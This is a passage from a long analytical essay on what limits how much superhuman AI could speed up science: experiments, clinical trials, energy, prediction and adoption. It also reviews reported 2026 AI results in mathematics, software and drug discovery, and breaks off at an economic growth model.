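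Amodei lists five factors that would hold back even his "country of geniuses": the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent complexity, constraints from humans, and physical law. He expects these factors to slow AI down heavily at first, then less and less. He therefore rejects both the view that such an AI would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. Equipment and energy supply would also be limits, because they take years to build even when people know what to build.

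### Can thought replace experiments?

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody, however clever, could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers. Experiments give contradictory results, which require more experiments, and nobody can speed up the metabolism of the cells involved.

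Thinking can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but, as Amodei notes, too little data to choose between them. The research centre CERN approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008, and the collider's proposed successor wouldn't start before the mid-2040s. Smarter physicists might design a better machine and get it built sooner, but they would still have to wait for its data.

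People haven't learned everything that existing data can teach them. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder, while others showed that fish oil causes the opposite changes. Nobody had connected the two. A small trial later found that fish oil helped patients with one form of the disease. A machine could look for many more such links, though each would still need a trial.

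Simulations can also replace some experiments. Kelly agrees that they help people pick promising options, but says they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, and that people still have to check them against real events at normal speed. Research on proteins provides evidence for both sides. A standard simulation advances about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time, so simulating one millisecond of a protein's movement takes 500 billion steps, or nearly six days at a million steps a second. However, biologists often need only the protein's final shape, which AI can now predict without simulating the folding. The AI learned to do so from well over 100,000 structures that people had measured in experiments over several decades.

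Thinkism is a mistake, but Amodei doesn't make it in his forecast. Kelly's example is an AI that reads about past experiments and produces working nuclear fusion "in a day". Amodei imagines an AI that spends five to ten years directing experiments, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. To refute him, Kelly would have to show that scientists already choose their experiments about as well as anyone could, or that they can't run many more.

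### Fewer rounds, and more experiments in each

Even if thinking were instant, a project would still have to wait for its experiments, as Amdahl's law implies. Any further speedup would have to come from needing fewer rounds of experiments.

Running more experiments at once can reduce the number of rounds needed, even when each experiment builds on the last. For example, a researcher might want to find which of 1,000 possible doses of a chemical is the lowest that kills a cell culture. She can test the middle dose, discard half the range and repeat, or test several doses in each round to finish in fewer rounds.

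| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests | Time at three weeks a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 weeks |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 9 weeks |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 3 weeks |

Extra equipment can therefore save time, but she can't get an answer in under three weeks, however many dishes she uses. Better thinking also lets her use less equipment. If a theory or simulation ruled out all but 100 of the doses, she could find the answer in two rounds of nine tests each.

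Automated laboratories could supply the extra tests. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days while searching for a better catalyst. In 2023 a laboratory in Berkeley, California, where robots mix, heat and analyse powders, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists disputed that any of the materials were new, partly because they thought the software had analysed the measurements incorrectly. The robots removed the wait for people to carry out the experiments, but somebody still had to interpret the results well, and superhuman thinking would help most with that.

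Robots can't make cells divide faster. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, mice live for two or three years, and it might take decades to find out whether a treatment for ageing works. Researchers can shorten these waits only by finding an early sign that reliably predicts the later result. Amodei guesses that reliable signs of ageing may be the most important thing researchers need to extend human life, because they would allow much quicker trials.

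It is hard to know which signs reliably show that a treatment helps patients. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed them. A large American trial in the late 1980s found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. A superintelligence might have suspected that the drugs were harmful, but someone would still have had to follow patients long enough to find out.

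### A new medicine from idea to approval

Drug development is an example of how these limits combine. The clinical trial figures below cover 2011 to 2020 and come from BIO, a biotechnology trade group. The figures for the two earlier stages come from a 2010 analysis by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly.

| Stage | Typical time | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and designing a candidate | 4.5 years | 51% |
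| Safety tests in the laboratory and in animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase I trials (mainly safety) | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II trials (first signs that it works) | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III trials (large tests against a placebo or an existing treatment) | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | 91% |

The whole process takes about 16 years, and only 7.9% of the candidates that enter human trials reach the market.

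If thinking were instant, a drug programme would be shorter only by the time now spent thinking. As a rough guess, suppose that thinking, planning and writing take up half of the first stage and a quarter of everything afterwards. Removing that time would save about five years and leave just under 11, so each medicine would arrive about one and a half times as fast.

The development of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine gives a rough idea of which limits would remain if thinking took very little time. The company and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence within about two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Making and testing it took almost all of the 11 months in between. The design was so quick only because it drew on many years of earlier research.

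Choosing better candidates would also help, because most of the effort in drug development goes into medicines that fail. If a Phase I trial needs 50 patients, a Phase II trial 200 and a Phase III trial 2,000, then at today's success rates the industry enrolls about 5,800 patients for each medicine that regulators approve. These trial sizes are round numbers, and real trials vary widely.

Suppose AI chose candidates so well that success rates rose to 80%, 70% and 85% in the three phases and 95% at review.

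| Candidates | Chance of approval | Patients per approval | Approvals from the same number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 7.9% | 5,800 | 1 |
| Better chosen | 45% | 2,900 | 2 times as many |
| Perfectly chosen | 100% | 2,250 | 2.6 times as many |
| Better chosen, with twice the effect | 45% | 1,100 | 5 times as many |

The chance of approval rises almost sixfold in the second row, but the number of approvals only doubles because far more candidates now reach Phase III, which uses the most patients. A larger gain requires medicines that work better as well as fail less often. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a medicine with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many. The last row applies this to Phase III.

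Some evidence already suggests that developers can choose better drug candidates without extra trials. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that medicines were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval if human genetic data supported their mechanism. How much more a superintelligence could improve these choices is unknown, because some of the reasons candidates fail may not be in any existing data.

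Safety limits how small the trials can get. If none of *n* patients has a side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A trial that gave a medicine to 500 people could miss a fatal reaction that affects one patient in 200, even if the medicine worked well for everyone else.

The time each medicine takes to reach approval and the number approved each year can change independently. Better candidates could multiply annual approvals fivefold even if every medicine still spent a decade in trials, but the increase wouldn't show up until about ten years after the AI arrived. Faster paperwork would get each medicine approved sooner, but if hospitals recruited the same number of trial patients each year, annual approvals would soon return to their old level.

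Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years depends on both kinds of improvement. He argues that trials are slow mostly because today's medicines barely work. The average cancer drug, for example, extends life by only a few months. He expects very effective medicines to take about a year from start to finish, which would allow "a few tries" within the decade, while today's pace wouldn't leave time for one.

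A year seems plausible for an infection or a fast-growing cancer. The COVID-19 trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus, which let researchers compare the vaccine and placebo groups within months. A medicine to prevent Alzheimer's disease would take much longer to test because healthy volunteers might not develop symptoms for ten years or more. Amodei's forecast is therefore much more convincing for laboratory discoveries and acute illnesses than for slow diseases, unless researchers find early signs that regulators trust.

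### Equipment, energy and physical law

Most ways around slow experiments require more equipment. A superintelligence might design a laboratory in an hour, but builders would still have to pour the concrete and wait for suppliers. An advanced chip factory costs around $20 billion and takes several years to build.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in a 2025 essay that AI could eventually overcome this limit too, through what they call an "industrial explosion". In their first stage, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year. Much later, they think, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

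If automated laboratories doubled every year, the world would have 20 times as many after a little over four years. But to keep that up, the number of mines, power stations and specialised machines would also have to double every year. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine contains parts from hundreds of suppliers. AI would have to speed up the slowest of these suppliers or design chips that could be made without them. Robots would also have to become far more capable than the laundry-folding ones that Erdil expects by the end of 2027.

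Energy would remain a limit because adding supply takes years, a delay that the price of electricity doesn't fully reflect. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the typical American power project that opened in 2023 had applied to join the grid about five years earlier. AI could do the engineering studies for such a project quickly, but it couldn't build the transformers or persuade landowners to accept a new power line.

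Thinking also uses energy. Suppose a machine researcher needs one kilowatt, about as much as a single AI chip and its cooling. Ten million of them, as many as there are human researchers today, would need 10 gigawatts, under 1% of the world's electricity. But 10 billion would need nearly three times all the electricity the world generates. Most of the growth in machine thinking would therefore have to come from more efficient software and chips.

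Physical law limits that efficiency, but today's chips are far from the limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's AI chips use hundreds of millions of times as much for one arithmetic operation. Each operation involves many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but engineers still have a great deal of room to improve. Other physical limits already affect us. No signal can travel faster than light, so a message will always take at least three minutes to reach Mars.

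A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way around most of Amodei's limits, because AI would put far more thought into them than civilisation has put into any topic. This is a good reason to doubt claims that something outside physics is impossible. It is a weaker reason to expect the limits to be overcome in the next decade, because a way around a limit may take years to build and test.

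### How far ahead could a superintelligence predict?

Some systems are hard to predict however well anyone understands them. If small errors in a weather forecast double every day, measuring today's weather twice as precisely extends the forecast by only one day, and measuring it 1,000 times as precisely extends it by about ten. Better thinking can correct mistakes in the forecasting model, but it can't recover measurements that nobody took. Meteorologists generally put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks, and forecasts are already useful more than a week ahead.

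The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that such limits also restrict how useful greater intelligence can be. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) replies that a limit on prediction doesn't mean that people are close to it. His main evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which participants predicted events such as missile tests and elections. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did 100 days ahead, although most had no special knowledge of the subjects.

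Sotala also cites research suggesting that people's mental simulations usually include only about three causes and six steps. A machine could keep track of thousands and correct the simulation whenever it went wrong. He adds that how predictable a subject is depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting. They think skilled teams with simple software can already extract almost all the useful information from the available data.

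The tournaments don't settle this. They show that ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit, which fits Sotala's view, but the superforecasters could have been close to it. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in Asia Times, takes a position between the two. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which improves it less and less as it approaches a perfect sphere. He doesn't think individual people have reached that point, and he expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed.

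Sotala's more important point for science and technology is that success rarely depends on predicting everything in advance. A chess master can't calculate a whole game from the first move, but still beats a novice by responding better to each new position. Engineers also avoid much of the problem by building things that behave predictably. An autopilot doesn't forecast each gust, because it can correct the plane's course afterward. Complexity therefore limits forecasts of the weather, elections and economies much more than it limits invention.

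Sotala goes further, arguing that AI could learn many subjects mostly from existing material, without waiting to interact with the world. This works well for mathematics and software security. For social behaviour, he suggests that an AI could test its predictions against the huge amount of conversation recorded online. But he concedes that physics would probably need new experiments. Recordings also can't show how people would respond to something new, such as an unfamiliar medicine or law.

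### Laws, habits and slow adoption

Human rules and habits may be the hardest of these limits to put a date on. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but achieved much less than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but thinks human imperfections, institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei expects.

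The most developed case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish four steps: inventing new AI methods, building products with them, people deciding to use those products, and the slower spread of the products through society. Each step has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in AI methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

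Their main historical example is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by adding electric motors to their old buildings. The benefits came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, changed how they organised work, and hired and trained people differently.

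Safety slows adoption too. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to play chess better than any person. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The program had learned to use a doctor's prescription of antibiotics as one of its signs of sepsis.

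They apply the same reasoning to gaining new knowledge. Testing drugs or economic policies means experimenting on people, and they think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly. Ajeya Cotra, discussing this idea with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, points out that it would slow AI both because developers have to wait for data from real use and because people may refuse to be "guinea pigs".

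Electricity may be a poor guide to superintelligence in one respect, because it couldn't redesign a factory. A machine better than any expert could plan the new layout, write the training materials and answer workers' questions. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* mentions a related objection to the idea that each advance in AI must wait for people to deploy the last one. The objection is that an AI that became extremely good at coding might gain general skills that let it learn other work with much less feedback.

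Even so, a machine can't accept legal liability for a hospital or vote for a law in parliament. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite its obvious drawbacks. People already know that it should be modernised, without help from a superintelligence. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly criticise writers who expect AGI to do away with human institutions and leave only progress.

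Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in May 2026. They cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who had noted that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These facts fit their theory, but they would also fit a world in which AI wasn't good enough yet, so they are weak evidence about what would happen after superintelligence.

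In the same essay they make an exception for misuse. A criminal who uses AI to attack a computer network doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. The same is true of some research. A mathematician can use a new proof the day she reads it, and a start-up can adopt a new design without persuading an established company to change. Slow adoption therefore limits how hospitals, schools and governments use discoveries much more than it limits discovery.

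Kapoor and Narayanan have also become more open about what could prove them wrong. A day after the May essay, they and three colleagues wrote that evidence was mounting that AI agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They had already acknowledged that self-improving AI could prove them wrong, and METR's findings at Anthropic make that possibility harder to dismiss. But their theory doesn't depend on AI progress being slow, because they think most of the limits lie outside the AI.

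### Which limits would go?

The times below are rough and assume that machines already think far better than people. Several also depend on other advances. For example, Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time assumes capable robots.

| Limit | With cheap, superhuman thinking | Rough time, and where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, analysis and writing between experiments | Removed | |
| Papers nobody has connected and data nobody has analysed | Removed, for material that a machine can read | |
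| Number of rounds of experiments | Loosened | Major discoveries in biology about 10 times as often, giving 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 (Amodei) |
| Clinical trials | Loosened, mainly for very effective medicines | About 1 year each instead of 10 (Amodei) |
| Laboratories, factories and robots | Loosened | Tenfold output within a few years, then doubling about once a year (Davidson and Hadshar) |
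| Electricity supply | Loosened | About 5 years for an American power project at today's pace (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory) |
| Very large scientific instruments | Loosened | 14 years from approval to start-up for the last big collider (CERN) |
| Adoption by large organisations | Loosened | Decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) |
| Results that appear only after years, with no reliable early sign | Unchanged | |
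| Forecasts of chaotic systems beyond a certain horizon | Almost unchanged | |
| The speed of light and the minimum energy of computation | Unchanged | |

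## What has happened in fields where AI already does much of the thinking?

Mathematics, software and medicine provide early evidence of what happens when AI does much of the thinking. They depend on the physical world to different degrees. Mathematics needs almost no experiments, software has to run on real machines and find users, and a medicine has to work in a patient's body. In all three, AI has sped up the step it does best, but the people who use the results have benefited much less.

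### Mathematics: hundreds of results in a few months

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presented an AI system's solution to this problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time, and the AI found a case in which it does.

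About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, a combined 100 years of running time. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices. People had already done much of the groundwork, and mathematicians expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026) explains that in OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, but many mathematicians care more about the version without one. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed to have proved that version too, with help from AI.

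The most famous result came from Alpöge on the same day. Working with Anthropic's Claude, he proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had spent a century proving theorems that assume the hypothesis, and his proof establishes all of them.

OpenAI made its largest release on 6 October, publishing 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. thezvi (2026) adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that most results came from a single prompt telling the model to solve the problem even if it was open.

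That is about nine result families for every 100 problems. Epoch AI found a lower success rate when it gave AI a fixed budget to work on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI solved two, or 3%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the problems and budgets differed, but both show that AI still fails at most of the open problems it tries. Its successes can be very cheap, though. In August, OpenAI solved ten open problems with about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

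In mid-November, before the Riemann proof, Paul Christiano told Patel that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models had produced hundreds of results in about a month. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026) reports him saying that the month's progress would have made for a very productive decade.

Whether he is right depends on which problems count. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and found that mathematicians solved about three famous ones a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI. In 2026 people claimed solutions to 13, all with AI. That is about four ordinary years of solutions, though physicists have yet to assess one of them, a candidate theory of quantum gravity. But thezvi cites a ranking in which the October release alone solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems. If those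 results hold up, a decade in a month is a reasonable description of the *problem-solving*.

Mathematicians also invent concepts and decide which questions are worth asking. A count of solved problems leaves out this work, and progress on it is much harder to count. In a July 2026 interview (*Grant Sanderson*), Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a good one.

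### Is checking now the limit?

Checking a difficult proof used to take years. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that 12 referees studied it for four years and could say only that they were 99% sure. Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check. An AI model converted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into such a form in 17 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

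These newer proofs use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows logically. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. One of these versions checked the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in 28 minutes.

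The code also has to prove the *right* statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked this. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves. A day after the announcement, the communities had "full confidence" in the proof.

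| Result | State of checking by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | The Lean code compiles, and most mathematicians think the proof is correct |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs; OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Several independent checkers accept the proof |
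| Navier–Stokes without a force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | Incomplete, because in late November the key numerical calculation was still unpublished |

*AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) describes the missing calculation in the last row. None of these results has won a prize yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the Millennium problems, awards a prize only after at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the solution.

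Within about a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts that had not been checked by computer. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the majority that have no Lean proof.

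Even finding the interesting results takes time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought seven were relevant, and only one of the 30 had a Lean proof.

Suppose an expert needs a month to check each result family that has no Lean proof. If 58% of the 372 families lack one, checking them all would take one person about 216 months, or 18 years. A few hundred mathematicians could do it in a month if they worked on nothing else, so the limit is how much of their attention these papers deserve. AI is also taking over this work. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the start-up Axiom used AI agents to translate a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean.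 New proofs in those subjects can now build on it, which should make them easier to check.

Checking proofs is therefore a temporary bottleneck, but understanding them is a harder one to remove. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge estimates that a readable version of the Riemann proof would be more than 250,000 pages long, which would take more than 34 years to read at 20 pages a day.

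But AI can help here too. By late November, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. If a readable version shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 1,100 pages long. It would still be very hard, but specialists could realistically study it, although shorter code isn't necessarily easier to understand.

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have argued since 1979 that a theorem becomes knowledge only after people have criticised, generalised and absorbed it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" that uses up a limited supply of human attention.

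Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. According to AiF's *Математики оказались в сложном положении из-за ИИ*, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had made his work easier, although he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. A machine could build on verified theorems in the same way. Human understanding therefore limits what people learn from machine mathematics more than it limits how much mathematics machines can produce.

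Understanding probably matters most for applications. *From Solving to “Digesting”*, written for Nautilus by a mathematician with 45 years' experience, gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors combined several areas of mathematics and had to notice that medical images had the right structure. People have had little time to find such uses for the October results. These include a method for multiplying matrices, an operation that takes up much of the world's computing power. The method is faster in principle, but when OpenAI released it, nobody had found a case in which it was faster in practice.

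### Software: more code, but not many more users

Programmers can test much of their work on a computer, so one might expect software development to speed up almost as much as mathematics. A study by He and colleagues found that 802 developers were submitting pull requests at 2.09 times their baseline rate. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting.

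A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because deadlines, new projects and changes in staff also affect how many pull requests people submit. Pull requests are also a crude measure of output, because a corrected typo counts as much as a new feature and a developer can split the same work into more pieces.

Randomised experiments with earlier tools found smaller gains. In three experiments published by Cui, Demirer and colleagues in 2025, companies randomly gave some of their 4,867 developers access to an AI assistant that suggested code as they typed. Access raised the number of pull requests they completed by 26%. The assistants of 2026 can write whole programs, so a larger effect is plausible, but we can't tell from these experiments how much of the 2.09 comes from better tools.

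In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported findings by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came 1.3 times as fast, then by Amdahl's law coding would make up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This estimate is rough because the 2.8 figure (a 180% increase) is the top of a range, and because some of the extra code was probably never meant for release. But it fits most programmers' experience that writing code is a minority of the job.

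Code review seems to be one of the new bottlenecks. Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, analysed data on more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests than teams that used it little, but their reviews took 91% longer. Faros has a commercial interest in finding problems that its product can measure, and teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern makes sense because a developer who can produce twice as many changes needs twice as much of her colleagues' time to review them, unless AI does some of the reviewing.

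Faster review wouldn't necessarily raise downloads. People have limited time to try new programs, so a thousand new note-taking apps mostly compete with one another. The extra programs may also be less useful than the earlier ones. However, download counts leave out some benefits. A scheduling program that a hospital writes for itself may save its staff hours every week without ever being downloaded.

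These figures cover software in general. The speed-up of AI research, discussed earlier, may be larger because AI companies have the best models and always have more experiments to run.

### Biology: what a chatbot adds at the laboratory bench

Laboratory work also requires physical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of standard virology tasks in the summer of 2025.

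Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). That is too few to show whether AI helped or hurt. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, but chance could plausibly explain that difference too.

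The low completion rates are more informative than the difference between the groups. A chatbot can explain how to keep cells free of contamination, but the user still has to do it by hand, and each failed attempt can waste days. Biologists already have the necessary manual skills, so AI might help them much more. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026, and as of October nobody had published a similar trial with newer ones.

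Anthropic made a more ambitious claim on 23 September 2026, when it announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group's account is right, people had done years of slow laboratory work before the AI contributed. Claude could still have noticed something important in their findings, but the case is poor evidence that AI can make such discoveries without findings like these. OpenAI faced a similar dispute over Navier–Stokes because Buckmaster had used its products in his own research, though the company denied using his work. As more scientists consult the same few AI systems, it will get harder to tell which ideas came from AI.

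Automated laboratories can remove much of the manual work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 chose the tests and Ginkgo's robots ran them. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply, using the working parts of cells instead of living cells. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the best one made the protein for 40% less than the previous best method.

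Each round averaged about 6,000 tests, far more than a person could prepare by hand, but GPT-5 still needed six rounds in sequence. The companies reported the result themselves, it concerned a single protein, and people still prepared materials and supervised the robots. But cheaper proteins are useful, and this is one of the clearer cases in which AI measurably improved a physical result.

### AI-designed medicines in trials

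The best-known test of AI in medicine is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI helped choose both the protein to target and the molecule. The company went from a target to a drug candidate in about 18 months, a stage that typically takes 4.5 years.

Rentosertib then entered trials that ran at human speed. In a Phase II trial that Insilico published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and the disease progresses over years. About six years after the project began, the drug still needed larger trials.

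Another drug, zasocitinib, has gone further. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from Schrödinger that combines molecular simulations with machine learning, then sold it to the drug company Takeda. In December 2025 Takeda announced that zasocitinib had beaten a placebo in two Phase III trials in people with psoriasis, a skin disease. But an approved medicine already targeted the same protein, so the software helped find a better molecule, not a new way to treat the disease.

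Other candidates have failed. In May 2025, Recursion, which uses AI to analyse images of cells, dropped a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs that it worked.

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues counted such successes and failures across the industry. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed Phase I, 21 (88%) succeeded, as did four of the ten (40%) that had completed Phase II. The rates given earlier for all drugs were 52% in Phase I and 29% in Phase II.

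These numbers suggest that AI is already good at designing molecules that people can safely take, which is most of what Phase I tests. The Phase II figure is too uncertain to show an improvement, since four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. Success in Phase II depends more on whether the drug's target causes the disease, which biologists often don't know in advance. If the Phase I success rate rose to 88% and later success rates stayed the same, the overall chance of approval would rise from 7.9% to about 13%.

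### What does the contrast between fields support?

The contrast supports the idea that abundant machine thinking moves the bottleneck, though not always to the physical world. Software needs no laboratory, yet programmers' gains shrank before reaching users almost as much as one might expect in medicine. The remaining work in software is mostly reviewing code, deciding what to build and persuading people to use it. Fields where a computer can check the answer seem to gain most, and AI companies can also train their models most easily in those fields.

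Part of the contrast between fields comes from how people measure progress. They count a mathematical result once the proof is correct, software once someone downloads it, and a medicine once it helps patients. If we judged the October manuscripts by how many engineers or doctors use them, mathematics would look no faster than the other fields so far, while medicine would look much faster judged by its number of promising molecules.

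The results from medicine also reflect older AI. Companies used the AI of several years ago to design the drugs now in late trials, and a drug designed with the models of late 2026 probably won't have Phase II results until around 2030. We can therefore infer little from the weak effects so far about what current AI will do for medicine, and even less about what superintelligence would do.

Today's systems are not much better than people at most work. They are especially weak at choosing what is worth doing and explaining it clearly, the skills that now limit software and mathematics. A superintelligence would by definition be much better at both, so flat downloads are poor evidence that it would achieve little. The drug trials are better evidence of a lasting limit, because testing a lung drug still means waiting to see whether patients are breathing better a year later, however clever its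 designer is.

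## How much faster growth do economic models allow?

Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth so fast that incomes become infinite before 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible, so that result means only that growth accelerates until the model no longer applies. The estimates differ mostly because of a few assumptions, above all about how much essential work will still need people.

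### From machine work to growth

A standard formula has two inputs. *K* is the amount of machine work, including machine thinking, and *L* is the amount of work that machines can't do. Output is

*Y* = [*aK*^*p* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*p*]^(1/*p*),

where *a* is the weight of machine work and *p* sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *p*). Suppose *a* is 0.5, *L* stays at 1 and *K* starts at 1, so output also starts at 1.

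| Elasticity | *p* | Output when *K* = 10 | Output when *K* = 100 | Output with unlimited *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
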